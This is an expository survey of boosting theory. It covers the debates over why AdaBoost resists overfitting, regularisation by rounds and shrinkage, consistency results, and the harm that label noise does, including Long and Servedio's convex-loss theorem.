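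In their rejoinder, Friedman and colleagues gave an example that can be solved exactly. Each point in a fixed set has one observed label $y$, drawn at random, and the estimated probability of $+1$ is $(1+ay)/2$, where $a$, between 0 and 1, controls how closely the estimate follows the observed label. If one label has a probability of 0.9 at every point, a fresh label differs from the observed one 18% of the time. For every positive $a$, the predicted label is the observed one, so the error rate on fresh labels is also 18%. The expected exponential loss on fresh labels is lowest at $a = 0.64$, where it is 0.77. It rises to 2.6 at $a = 0.99$ and 25 at $a = 0.9999$, and grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1.

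This example shows how a flat curve of classification errors can hide overfitting. The error rate can also be high even when the curve is flat, since the best classifier in the example would be wrong only 10% of the time. The insensitivity of error counts explains why test error might not rise, but it doesn't explain why test error on the letter data kept falling after boosting had fit the training data perfectly.

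### Objections to the 2000 paper

Breiman objected to this omission in his comment. In ordinary logistic regression, adding variables keeps improving the fit, but the test error eventually rises. If AdaBoost is a form of logistic regression, its test error should also rise after enough rounds. It almost never did, and Breiman wrote that "unless I am missing something, there is no explanation in the paper". He suspected that AdaBoost's later rounds work more like averaging over randomly varied trees.

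Freund and Schapire made the same objection. They added that the paper's analysis gives no provable bound on the error for new cases, while their own bounds, though loose, held for any population. Friedman and his co-authors replied that one could derive such bounds for LogitBoost too.

The paper offered three possible reasons for the resistance but did not test them. Later rounds mostly affect examples near the decision boundary, since other examples have large scores that are hard to reverse. Fitting one term at a time, or stagewise, gives a less variable result than fitting all of them jointly. Error counts are also less sensitive to overfitting than other measures. In his comment on the paper, Andreas Buja treated stagewise fitting as the most important reason. He thought the protection would disappear at once if a program refitted all the votes together.

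The 2000 paper also included a case in which the test error rose. The two classes came from ten-dimensional normal distributions with the same centre and different spreads, with 400 examples of each class and a lowest possible error of 25%. With boosted stumps, the error rose slowly after about 50 rounds. Breiman called it the first convincing counterexample he had seen, but contrasted it with hundreds of data sets on which boosting had not overfit.

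### Testing the advice that followed

Because the statistical view treats the score as an estimate of log-odds, it led to advice to choose base classifiers that suit the shape of the log-odds, use a loss that tolerates noise, and limit the fit as in any other regression. Mease and Wyner tested this advice on simulated data, for which they knew the lowest possible error.

In their main design, each example has 20 measurements drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1. The correct label depends on whether the first five add up to more than 2.5, and one label in ten is flipped at random, so the lowest possible error is 10%. They trained on 200 examples for 1,000 rounds and averaged over 100 repetitions. The base classifiers were trees with eight leaves, except where noted in the table.

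| Advice | Comparison | Result after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Use stumps if the best boundary is additive | stumps against eight-leaf trees | error 3.1 points higher with stumps; trees better in 96 of 100 runs |
| Use logistic loss if labels are noisy | LogitBoost against AdaBoost | error 3.1 points higher with LogitBoost; AdaBoost better in 96 |
| Shrink each step | a tenth of the usual vote against the full vote | error 2.1 points higher with shrinkage; full votes better in 95 |
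| Restrict the trees | at least 15 examples per leaf against no minimum | error 0.5 points higher with the restriction; free trees better in 67 |
| Stop early | round 1 against round 1,000, with 256-leaf trees and 5,000 examples whose labels are pure noise | error 1.2 points lower at round 1,000; lower in 99 |

In the simulation, the stumps' test error rose from very early on, while the larger trees' error kept falling and ended at 24.6%. This result contradicts the reasoning behind the advice about stumps. Each stump tests a single measurement, so a vote of stumps is a sum of functions of one measurement each, which is enough for a boundary like "the first five add up to more than 2.5". Larger trees add combinations of measurements that the problem doesn't require, and by that reasoning these should only fit noise.

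When Mease and Wyner removed the label noise, stumps did better in 81 of the 100 runs. This agrees with the simulation behind the original advice, in which Friedman and colleagues used noiseless classes separated by a sphere. For three of their four boosting algorithms, the error after 800 rounds was 5.4% with stumps and 7.2% with eight-leaf trees. The disagreement is therefore about noisy data, where one would expect large trees to do worst.

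The pure-noise experiment is the most surprising. Each of 5,000 training examples had a 20% chance of the label $+1$, whatever its measurements, so the best classifier always predicts $-1$ and is wrong 20% of the time. AdaBoost with 256-leaf trees fitted all the training labels, including the roughly 1,000 that were $+1$. Its test error rose at first, then fell, and averaged 20.0% after 1,000 rounds. Stopping at the first rise would have given a worse classifier.

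The implied probabilities were far too extreme, which the theory allows. In the main design, every true probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so the ideal score is 1.10 or −1.10. After ten rounds, nearly all of AdaBoost's estimates were below 0.01 or above 0.99. On fresh data, the exponential loss grew exponentially for all 1,000 rounds while the share of misclassified cases fell. Stopping when this loss began to rise would have meant stopping after one round.

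A second design, with labels that alternate across ten stripes of one measurement, gave similar results except for shrinkage, which lowered the error at round 1,000 and raised it only later, by 1.2 points at round 5,000.

### How much of this concerns the loss function

Several replies appeared with the paper, and some weaken the evidence in individual rows of the table. The optimisation researcher Kristin Bennett traced LogitBoost's rise in error to a numerical fault. In the striped design, after about 375 rounds, the training loss was so small that the algorithm's steps became too large and no longer lowered it. Until then LogitBoost had been competitive with AdaBoost, and she saw no overfitting if both stopped at the same high accuracy. The LogitBoost comparison is therefore poor evidence against logistic loss itself.

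Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani reran the main design with a different software package and confirmed that eight-leaf trees beat stumps. But stumps with shrinkage beat both, and the trees' advantage disappeared with 2,000 training examples or with logistic loss. They also denied that their view implied all the advice in the table. For example, they said it does not require smaller trees for noisier data or imply that test error must have a single low point.

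Bühlmann and Yu suggested that stumps did poorly because the log-odds in the main design are not additive, even though the boundary is. The log-odds jump from one constant to another as the sum of five measurements passes 2.5, and no sum of functions of single measurements can reproduce that jump. Bühlmann and Yu devised a model with additive log-odds, ran it on one data set of 100 examples, and found that stumps did better.

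Freund and Schapire saw the comparison as support for the margin explanation, because larger trees produce larger margins, which can outweigh the trees' greater complexity. Bennett's plots for the noisy data fit this. Without label noise, stumps predicted as well as larger trees or better, even though the larger trees still had larger margins. She examined only one run of each kind, but the result adds to the evidence that margins alone don't determine which base classifier is best.

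In their reply, Buja and Werner Stuetzle described a 2002 experiment in which Wyner doubled every vote that AdaBoost assigned. With a vote of $c = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, the factor by which each round multiplies the exponential loss, $(1-\varepsilon)e^{-c}+\varepsilon e^{c}$, becomes $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon) = 1$, so the loss never falls. With C4.5 trees, this version classified as well on average as ordinary AdaBoost. At least for large trees, then, lowering the exponential loss can't be what makes boosting accurate. Buja and Stuetzle thought it more likely that the constantly changing weights produce varied trees whose errors partly cancel, though they had no theory to show it.

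### "And Yet It Overfits"

The sharpest reply came from the statisticians Bickel and Ritov (2008), in *Response to Mease and Wyner*, subtitled "And Yet It Overfits". They accepted much of Mease and Wyner's paper, agreeing that larger trees may do better and that nobody had a precise explanation of why test error keeps falling after a perfect fit. But they rejected its case against early stopping and answered its examples with one of their own.

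They placed 500 training points at random on five concentric circles in a plane, with label probabilities that varied by location. They boosted eight-leaf trees for 2,000 rounds, used 200 further points to choose an early stopping round, and measured the error on another 1,500. AdaBoost did well at first, and the version stopped early remained decent, but the error of the continued run began to rise after some tens of rounds. By about round 800, it was only slightly below that of the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point. They wrote that, in this example, the claim that boosting does not overfit means at best that "it is simply a slow algorithm". They repeated the simulation a few tens of times with slightly different settings and never saw a contrary result.

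They then added eight irrelevant measurements to each point and were surprised that the long run now performed as well as the stopped one. Next they kept the irrelevant measurements but concentrated the points at 24 well-separated places in the plane. Stopping after about two rounds now worked very well, because the trees had isolated the 24 groups. The long run broke up the groups, and its error settled about halfway between those of the stopped run and nearest neighbour.

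Bickel and Ritov also asked why being able to run boosting for a long time without overfitting should count as a virtue. Even when a long run does no harm, it uses more computing time, often for a negligible gain over stopping early.

### The rejoinder

Mease and Wyner began their rejoinder by defining overfitting as a rise in the share of wrong labels, or test error, as rounds are added. They did not dispute that the implied probabilities overfit, and said that boosting was not among the best methods for estimating probabilities.

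Mease and Wyner reran Bühlmann and Yu's model 100 times instead of once. On average, error rose with stumps but not with trees, and the trees had lower error after 1,000 rounds. With samples of 100, the program sometimes failed because numbers became too large, and they excluded those runs. This could have biased the comparison, but samples of 200 caused no such failures and gave the same result. Bühlmann and Yu's single data set was too little to support their conclusion.

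They answered the success of shrunken stumps by pointing out that the error of those stumps rises too. On 200 examples, the stumps beat the trees only if stopped before about round 600, and in practice nobody knows the best stopping point in advance, though regularisation theory addresses how to choose it. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own table, which compares every method at round 1,000 and so favours the one that needs no stopping rule. Bühlmann and Yu estimated that LogitBoost, stopped at a sensible round, came within one point of AdaBoost.

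Mease and Wyner responded to the circle example by arguing that overfitting results largely from using low-dimensional examples. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, and in one dimension AdaBoost is known to approach the nearest-neighbour rule. They therefore expected the rise in error to vanish when Bickel and Ritov added eight measurements. They treated the 24 groups separately, because data with many repeated values behave very differently and are closer to the population setting of the statistical view.

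Dimension clearly matters but is not a sufficient explanation. The normal distributions in the 2000 paper had ten dimensions and Mease and Wyner's design had 20, yet the test error of boosted stumps rose in both. Larger trees do not reliably prevent this rise. In his comment on the 2000 paper, Greg Ridgeway used a variant of AdaBoost to boost trees on 1,000 examples with one measurement each. With stumps, the error was 21.5% after 100 rounds, close to the lowest possible error of 20.2%. With four-leaf trees, the error ended slightly higher than it would have been from always predicting the more common label.

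Slowness is an equally incomplete explanation. It fits the run on the circles, where the error drifted up towards that of nearest neighbour, but not the pure-noise run in 20 dimensions, where the error ended lower than it began and reached the lowest possible value. Bickel and Ritov's simulations with circles show that AdaBoost can overfit, and Mease and Wyner's simulations with trees show that noisy data do not always require early stopping. Neither set of simulations shows how often each happens in practice.

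The two camps were closer on how to check a particular run. Mease and Wyner advised counting wrong labels on held-out data when the goal is to predict labels. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani recommended choosing a model, as far as possible, by the loss that matters in the application. If a user needs to know whether an email is spam with probability 0.6 or 0.99, that loss measures how accurate the probabilities are, and a falling count of wrong labels is no reason to keep boosting.

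## Regularisation: rounds and step size as controls on fit

Mease and Wyner disagreed with Bickel and Ritov, based on simulations, about whether running AdaBoost for many rounds does harm. For a simpler kind of boosting, which uses squared error, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) derived a formula for the expected error after any number of rounds. Their paper, *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, shows that this method does overfit, but very slowly. The number of rounds and the size of each step control the overfitting. Both are forms of regularisation, which means any device that keeps a fitted model simpler or smoother than the data alone would make it.

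### Fitting the residuals again

Boosting with squared error predicts a number. The first round fits a base procedure, such as a smooth curve, to the observed responses. Each later round fits the same procedure to the residuals, which are the differences between the responses and the current predictions, and adds the result to the prediction. In 1977 the statistician John Tukey proposed one refit to the residuals, which he called "twicing". To classify, one codes the labels as $-1$ and $+1$ and takes the sign of the prediction.

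Bühlmann and Yu assumed that the base procedure is a linear smoother, meaning that each fitted value is a weighted sum of the responses, with weights that do not depend on the responses. One example is a smoothing spline with a fixed smoothing parameter, which sets the balance between fitting the data closely and keeping the curve smooth. If the smoother is also symmetric, one can write the $m$ responses as a sum of $m$ orthogonal patterns, and the smoother multiplies each pattern by its own factor $L$, an eigenvalue. For a spline, $L$ is close to 1 for broad trends and close to 0 for rapid wiggles.

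In a direction with eigenvalue $L$, the first round captures a share $L$ of what is there and leaves $1-L$ in the residuals. The second round captures the same share of the remainder and leaves $(1-L)^2$. After $T$ rounds the fit contains a share $1-(1-L)^T$ of the pattern, signal and noise alike. If the true signal is $\mu$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error in that direction is

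$$\mu^2(1-L)^{2T} \;+\; \sigma^2\big(1-(1-L)^T\big)^2 .$$

The first term is the squared bias, from signal not yet captured, and the second is the variance, from noise already captured.

Suppose two directions each have a noise variance of 1. One carries signal, with $L = 0.5$ and $\mu^2 = 4$, and the other is pure noise, with $L = 0.01$.

| Rounds | Squared bias | Variance, signal direction | Variance, noise direction | Total error |
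|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The best place to stop is round 2, because the total error only rises after that. But between rounds 10 and 20 it rises from 1.01 to 1.03, which would be hard to detect on a test set. The variance in the noise direction grows fastest around round 69, by about 0.005 a round, and then more and more slowly. Useless predictors do much more harm in ordinary regression, where each one adds a full unit of noise variance to the same total.

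More generally, if every eigenvalue is above 0 and at most 1, the squared bias shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds and the variance levels off. In the limit the model fits every response exactly, and its average error per direction equals the noise variance. Unless the smoother already reproduces the data exactly, some finite number of rounds of this kind of boosting gives a lower average error than running it forever. By contrast, boosting ordinary least squares on a fixed set of predictors changes nothing after the first round, because every eigenvalue is 0 or 1 and the residuals contain nothing that a second round could fit.

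The error can also appear to have levelled off when it is still far from its limit. In one of Bühlmann and Yu's simulations, with 100 points on a curve and a noise variance of 2, it took 761 rounds for the error to change by less than 0.01% a round. The error was then 1.09, and its eventual limit was 2.

AdaBoost with trees is not a linear smoother, because a tree's splits depend on the labels, so the formula applies to it only by analogy. The analogy helps explain why later rounds can keep reducing bias after the training error has reached zero. A classifier gets a training label right as soon as its score has the correct sign, when the residual may still be large. Bühlmann and Yu also argue, without a full proof, that classification should resist overfitting more than regression, because error counts are less sensitive to it. Their results on the letter data are consistent with this. With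 trees of about 30 leaves and a version of squared-error boosting that keeps the score between $-1$ and $1$, the lowest test error was 2.9%, at round 460, and the error stayed at or below 3.1% up to round 1,000.

### Degrees of freedom

Statisticians measure the complexity of a fit by its degrees of freedom. In ordinary regression this is the number of coefficients. For a linear smoother it is the sum of the eigenvalues, which after $T$ rounds of boosting is the sum of $1-(1-L)^T$ over all directions. In the example above it is 0.51 after one round, 1.09 after ten and 1.63 after a hundred. After a thousand rounds it is 2.00, whereas counting base fits would give 1,000.

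In their 2007 review *Boosting Algorithms*, Bühlmann and Hothorn extended this formula to a version of boosting that selects predictors. Each round finds the one predictor that best fits the residuals and adds a fraction of its fitted coefficient to the model. They used the resulting degrees of freedom in Akaike's information criterion, which adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of fit, and stopped at the round where the criterion was lowest. When they predicted body fat from nine body measurements in 71 women, the criterion chose 45 rounds, and resampling the data gave about 44.

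The formula treats the sequence of chosen predictors as if someone had fixed it in advance. Bühlmann and Hothorn acknowledged this as an approximation, but Hastie (2007), in a comment printed with the review, showed that it can be badly off. The exact definition measures how closely each fitted value $\hat y_i$ follows its own observation:

$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i) .$$

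Searching raises this covariance because it tends to pick whichever predictor happens to match the noise. Suppose ten predictors are uncorrelated with each other and unrelated to the response, and one round fits the best of them completely. The formula counts one degree of freedom, but the true figure is about 3.8.

Hastie's example used prostate cancer data and boosting with infinitesimally small steps, for which the exact degrees of freedom are known under certain conditions. Just before the second predictor entered the model, the fit had exactly 2 degrees of freedom, one for the intercept and one for the first predictor, but the formula gave 1.48. The formula is about right when one predictor is far stronger than the rest, because boosting fits it almost completely before another enters and the search adds almost no degrees of freedom. When many predictors are similarly strong, the second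 enters while the first one's coefficient is still close to zero. The exact value is still 2, and the formula falls short because it omits the degrees of freedom used in selecting the predictor.

In *Rejoinder*, Bühlmann and Hothorn (2007) agreed that their formula understates the degrees of freedom and makes the penalty too small, which would tend to let boosting run too long. They proposed counting the predictors selected so far and added this option to their software. In their simulations with only one relevant predictor, this count was too high at first. It was 2 from the first round, although the true value stayed below 1.5 for five rounds, and the old formula was accurate over the range of rounds worth considering. With ten relevant predictors out of 200, the old formula gave values that were far too low. For boosted splines, they could offer nothing better than the old formula. Both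 sides recommended cross-validation, which estimates the error on held-out data directly and doesn't require counting degrees of freedom.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage multiplies each new base fit by a small step size $\nu$, such as 0.1, before adding it to the model. For a linear smoother, this replaces every eigenvalue $L$ by $\nu L$, so it is the same as boosting a weaker smoother.

In the two-direction example, a step size of 0.1 lowers the eigenvalues to 0.05 and 0.001. The lowest total error is 0.80, at round 31, compared with 0.81 at round 2 with full steps. The gain in accuracy is negligible, but choosing when to stop becomes easier, because any round from 24 to 44 keeps the error below 0.85, whereas only rounds 2 and 3 do with full steps.

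Shrinkage doesn't remove the overfitting. After 1,000 small steps the error is 1.40, the same as after 100 full ones, and it still rises to 2 with further steps. Bühlmann and Hothorn denied having said that shrinkage prevents overfitting, and described it as an additional dimension of regularisation. Mease and Wyner found that shrinkage raised the error at round 1,000, but it is hard to judge the step size from this result because the amount of fitting done by a given round depends on the step size.

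Small steps matter more when the base procedure is too strong. Bühlmann and Yu boosted a spline with 20 degrees of freedom, which was so flexible that full steps increased the error from the start. When they shrank each fitted spline to a few per cent of its size and boosted for many rounds, the error came close to the lowest that any combination of step size and rounds could reach.

### Small steps and the L1 penalty

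With very small steps, boosting also comes close to a familiar kind of penalised fitting. The L1 norm of a vote is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which is the total that the margin divides by. Suppose one chose all the weights jointly so as to minimise the loss, with a limit $c$ on that sum:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-y_iF(x_i)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j|\alpha_j| \le c .$$

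A low limit $c$ allows only small scores, and raising it gradually traces out a path of solutions. When boosting uses a tiny step, each round adds that much weight to the base classifier that reduces the loss fastest, so the number of rounds times the step size plays the role of $c$. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, showed that boosting approximately solves the constrained problem at each point on this path, and in some cases solves it exactly. Stopping early therefore amounts to choosing a value of $c$.

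Hastie's comment gives conditions for the two paths to match exactly under squared error, where the penalised method is called the lasso. They match when the correlations among the predictors are limited in a particular way, and also whenever no lasso coefficient reverses direction as the limit rises. With many correlated predictors, the paths can differ. The lasso coefficients then soon start to move up and down, while the small-step boosting coefficients tend to be smoother and keep moving in one direction. Boosting would have to take occasional backward steps to follow the lasso in general.

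Rosset and colleagues also worked out where the path ends when some vote gets every training example right and the loss is exponential or logistic. As $c$ grows, the constrained solution approaches the vote whose smallest margin is as large as possible, because at a large total vote the examples with the smallest margins account for nearly all of the loss. In the earlier example with ten easy cases and one hard one, equal vote shares gave the hard case a larger margin than shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 did, but gave the easy cases smaller margins. The unequal shares have the lower summed exponential loss at a total vote of 10 (0.32 against 0.39), but the equal shares have the lower loss at 20 (0.014 against 0.022).

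Early in the path, minimising the loss can leave a hard case with a poor margin while improving margins elsewhere. The smallest margin becomes decisive only later. Breiman's arc-gv aimed to maximise the smallest margin throughout and often predicted worse than AdaBoost. In his lecture slides *Regularization Paths*, Hastie (2006) drew a similar practical conclusion from the theory, that the endpoint is not always of interest and "somewhere along the path is often better".

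These results describe AdaBoost only loosely. Its steps are not small, and Rudin and colleagues' cycling example shows that it can settle on a vote whose smallest margin is well below the largest achievable. The path can approach a separating vote only if some vote fits all the training labels.

### What the consistency theorems require

Boosting is consistent if its error tends to the lowest possible error as the training set grows. Margin bounds don't settle this.

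In *Process Consistency for AdaBoost*, Jiang (2004) proved that a number of rounds can be chosen for each sample size so that AdaBoost's error approaches the lowest possible as the sample grows. The proof starts from Breiman's result that, with unlimited data, AdaBoost's score converges to half the log-odds. For any fixed number of rounds, a run on a large enough sample closely matches the run on unlimited data. If the number of rounds grows slowly enough with the sample, the two runs stay close while the score approaches half the log-odds. The proof does not specify how slowly the number of rounds must grow, so it gives no stopping rule.

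Jiang's theorem needs the following conditions:

- The measurements have a probability density on a bounded region.
- The log-odds of the label are finite and change continuously across that region.
- Weighted sums of base classifiers can approximate any reasonable function of the measurements.
- The base class has a finite VC dimension and is compact, roughly meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences.

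The theorem's condition on the log-odds excludes noiseless problems, because finite log-odds mean that both labels are possible everywhere. It also excludes Mease and Wyner's main design, where the log-odds jump at the boundary.

Bartlett and Traskin report in *AdaBoost is Consistent* (2007) that Tong Zhang and Bin Yu proved consistency in 2005 for a version of boosting with restricted step sizes. Bartlett and Traskin then showed that unmodified AdaBoost is consistent if it stops after $m^a$ rounds, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $a$ is any fixed exponent between 0 and 1. They dropped the conditions on the density and the log-odds, and required only that the base class have a finite VC dimension and be rich enough. Trees with one more leaf than there are measurements per example are rich enough for every population, but stumps are not when there are two or more measurements,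 because a vote of stumps is always additive.

The restriction on rounds has the same source as the first generalisation bound for AdaBoost. The proof includes a penalty that grows roughly with the square root of $T/m$, so the number of rounds $T$ must grow more slowly than the sample size $m$ for the penalty to vanish. The proof also caps the score at a limit that rises slowly with the sample size, which keeps the exponential loss from becoming too large on new examples without changing any predicted label.

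The rule is not much help to someone with 10,000 emails. An exponent of 0.5 allows 100 rounds and one of 0.9 allows about 4,000, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them. Its guarantee on how fast the training loss approaches its target is also extremely weak. Halving that part of the bound can require increasing the number of rounds from 10 to about 10,000. Because the theorem states only a sufficient condition, it does not imply that longer runs fail.

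Results for squared error are more precise. For a smooth curve in one measurement, Bühlmann and Yu proved that boosted cubic splines achieve the best possible rate of improvement as the sample grows, if stopped at the right time. If the true curve has two derivatives, the number of rounds should grow with the sample size $m$ like $m^{4/5}$, and if it has three, like $m^{4/7}$. A tenfold larger sample therefore needs about 6.3 times as many rounds in the first case and 3.7 times as many in the second. Since nobody knows how smooth the true curve is, the stopping point has to be chosen from the data. With both methods tuned as well as possible, boosting had 12% lower error than a single spline at 1,000 points, but the difference was negligible at 25 to 100 points.

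Later theorems establish consistency in other settings. In *Boosting for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, Bühlmann (2006) proved that squared-error boosting is consistent even when the number of predictors grows almost exponentially with the sample size, if the true coefficients have a bounded L1 norm. In *Boosting with the Logistic Loss is Consistent*, Telgarsky (2013) proved consistency for variants of AdaBoost that use logistic and similar losses, without an explicit penalty or constraint.

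### What happens without stopping

In 2002, Jiang had already constructed examples in which AdaBoost, if run forever, approaches an error above the lowest possible one, no matter how large the sample is. These examples disprove the general claim that AdaBoost never needs to be stopped, but they do not show that running it forever does harm on most problems, or even on most noisy ones.

In their rejoinder, Bühlmann and Hothorn were less certain than in their review that AdaBoost always overfits eventually. They wrote that the overfitting behaviour "is not well understood", and left open whether AdaBoost can run forever without overfitting on some relevant class of problems. Their later position is better supported, since, as they pointed out, only a proof could answer the question.

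They still recommended early stopping in practice because, by their reading, Mease and Wyner's examples gained only one or two percentage points from continuing, whereas failing to stop can make results much worse when the aim is to estimate probabilities, predict a number or model survival times. This argument is strong for those tasks but weaker for predicting labels, where a long run may do as little harm as good.

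### Choosing the settings

Bühlmann and Hothorn advised fixing the step size at a small value such as 0.1 and concentrating on choosing the number of rounds. Citing experiments by Friedman, they reported that a small enough step may improve accuracy and almost never harms it, though it requires more rounds and more computing time. They also preferred base procedures with low variance, even if their bias is high, because later rounds can reduce bias.

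The best number of rounds varies widely from one problem to another. In Bühlmann and Yu's tests with stumps, squared-error boosting did best after 4 rounds on the heart-disease data, 25 on the ionosphere data and 176 on the breast cancer data. LogitBoost did best after 3, 157 and 27 rounds on the same datasets. The best number depends as much on the base procedure as on the data. On the body-fat data, Akaike's criterion gave 45 rounds when each step adjusted one linear term, but 2,891 when each step adjusted one small piece of a flexible curve.

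Cross-validation chooses the number of rounds by splitting the data into, say, five parts, holding out each in turn, and picking the number with the lowest average held-out error. The choice need not be exact when the error curve is flat. On the breast cancer data, the version of boosting with a bounded score had an error of 4.3% at the round chosen this way and 4.0% at the best round in hindsight.

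The best number of rounds depends on the held-out score used to choose it. According to Bühlmann and Hothorn, the logistic loss, which suits probabilities, usually reaches its minimum after far fewer rounds than the count of wrong labels does, so one stopping point often can't be best for both estimating probabilities and predicting labels.

Stopping at the first increase in error is also risky. When Bühlmann and Yu boosted a very flexible base procedure called projection pursuit on the breast cancer data, the second round increased the test error, further rounds reduced it, and it later rose again and levelled off. Gradient-boosting libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM let users set the step size and the maximum number of rounds, and can end a run once the held-out score has not improved for a chosen number of rounds.

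## Label noise: where boosting does overfit

The number of rounds and the step size limit how closely boosting fits the training data as a whole, but neither distinguishes hard examples from mislabeled ones. AdaBoost raises the weight of any example that a base classifier misclassifies, whatever the reason. If the label is wrong, good base classifiers will keep predicting a different one, and the example's weight will keep growing.

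### How one wrong label gains weight

After each round, the examples that the latest base classifier misclassified carry half of the total weight. If its weighted error was $\varepsilon$, the round therefore multiplied the weight of each misclassified example by $1/(2\varepsilon)$ and the weight of every other example by $1/(2(1-\varepsilon))$.

Suppose that one of 1,000 training emails is ordinary mail mislabeled as spam. Every base classifier has a weighted error of 0.3 and predicts "ordinary mail" for this email. Each round then multiplies the mislabeled email's weight by 1.67 and the weight of any email the base classifier gets right by 0.71.

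| After round | Weight of the mislabeled email | Weight of an email that is right every time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.019% | 69 |
| 10 | 16.5% | 0.0035% | 4,800 |
| 12 | 45.9% | 0.0018% | 26,000 |

In round 13, any base classifier that still calls this email ordinary mail has a weighted error of at least 0.459, so the weak learner will probably return one that calls it spam. How much harm this does depends on the base class. A large tree may be able to put the email in its own leaf without changing its other predictions, but a stump has only one test, so it has to call many other emails spam too.

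The logistic loss gives badly misclassified examples much less relative weight. Under the exponential loss, an example with a score of 3 in the wrong direction has 20 times the weight of an example with a score of zero. Under the logistic loss it has about twice the weight, and the ratio never exceeds two, however wrong the score.

### Boosting, bagging and randomised trees

In a 1996 conference talk, Quinlan reported that boosted C4.5 trees did poorly on noisy labels. Dietterich followed up with a larger experiment on 33 data sets. He compared single C4.5 trees with boosting (at most 100 trees), bagging (200 trees) and his own method (200 trees), which picks each split at random from the 20 best candidates.

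Without added noise, boosting did best. It was significantly better than a single tree on 17 data sets and never significantly worse. It beat bagging on eight, lost to it on one and tied with it on 24. On the colic data, where Quinlan had seen boosting do harm, the error was 17.7% with boosting and 15.2% with a single tree, but the difference was not significant.

Dietterich then took nine data sets on which at least two of the methods had differed significantly, and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with wrong ones. The table gives boosting's wins, losses and ties, in that order.

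| Wrong labels | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomised trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

Boosting outperformed bagging without label noise but did worse when 5% of the labels were wrong. At 20%, boosting lost to a single tree on six of the nine data sets, while bagging beat a single tree on seven and lost on none. Dietterich's significance test finds false differences too often, so any single win or loss means little, but such a consistent reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

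He also checked the weights directly, on a data set called "sick" with 560 mislabeled training examples and 2,240 correct ones. The mislabeled fifth soon carried half of the total weight, or four times as much per example as the rest. AdaBoost's update gives them exactly half when the latest tree misclassifies all of them and nothing else. The individual trees were poor, with error rates close to 45%. Dietterich hypothesized, but did not test, that bagging may have an advantage here because each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, including some of the mislabeled ones, so different trees make different mistakes.

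The experiment compares finished classifiers, so it shows that noise leaves boosting with more error than the other methods, but not whether that error rose during training. Ridgeway's simulation from the same year comes closer to demonstrating overfitting in the ordinary sense, because boosted four-leaf trees ended up worse than always predicting the more common label.

### Long and Servedio's theorem

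Researchers usually attributed these failures to the exponential loss, and they proposed gentler losses partly to fix the problem. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2009), which extends a 2008 conference paper, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio concluded that no convex loss of the usual kind can guarantee a fix.

They considered boosters that choose votes to minimise the average of $\phi(yF(x))$, where the loss $\phi$ meets these conditions:

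- It is convex and never increases.
- It has a continuous derivative, which is negative at zero.
- It tends to zero as $yF(x)$ grows.

The exponential and logistic losses both qualify. By the theorem, for any such loss and any noise rate strictly between zero and one half, there is a data set on which some vote of the base classifiers gets every clean example right. But if each label flips independently at that rate, the vote that minimises the loss gets half of the examples wrong, which is no better than guessing.

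The construction uses only two base classifiers and four examples, two of them identical. Each base classifier returns a number between −1 and 1, with a larger magnitude meaning more confidence. All four correct labels are $+1$. The positions of the examples depend on a small number $\gamma$, chosen to suit the loss and the noise rate. For the exponential loss and 10% noise, $\gamma = 0.05$ works, and minimising the loss gives the two base classifiers votes of 1.27 and 2.01.

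| Example | Copies | First base classifier | Second base classifier | Final score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 | right |
| "Puller" | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 | right |
| "Penalizer" | 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 | wrong |

The first base classifier alone classifies all four examples correctly. With 10% noise, the ideal score for every example is half the log-odds, or 1.10. Giving the first base classifier a vote of about 1.10 produces roughly that score for the large-margin example, but scores of only about 0.06 for the other three. A vote of 20 would raise those three scores to 1, but each mislabeled copy of the large-margin example would then have a loss of $e^{20}$, about 485 million.

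Voting for the second base classifier lowers the loss much more efficiently. Each unit of this vote adds 0.25 to the puller's score and subtracts only 0.05 from each penalizer's. At the minimum loss, the two penalizers' scores are slightly below zero, and therefore wrong, but the vote avoids a few very large losses. The average loss there is 0.839, compared with 0.866 for the best vote that uses only the first base classifier.

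Stopping early does not help in general. Long and Servedio rotated the examples so that the harmful combination became a single base classifier, which the booster picks in its first round. Limiting the total vote does not help in general either. For each limit fixed in advance, they built a data set on which the error is close to one half. They suspected that choosing the limit from the data would not help either, but did not prove it.

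This failure is different from memorising noise. The booster sets only two voting weights and, in the theorem, is trained on the exact noisy distribution, so there is no sampling error to fit. The excess error is as high on the training data as on the test data, and it does not require many rounds of boosting.

### How far the theorem reaches

Its base classifiers return degrees of confidence, whereas ordinary AdaBoost uses plain votes of $-1$ and $+1$. Long and Servedio therefore ran an experiment with plain votes. They generated 4,000 examples with 21 measurements each, in which the majority of the 21 always gives the correct label, and then flipped 10% of the labels. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly for mistakes. The majority vote would have had a training error of about 10%.

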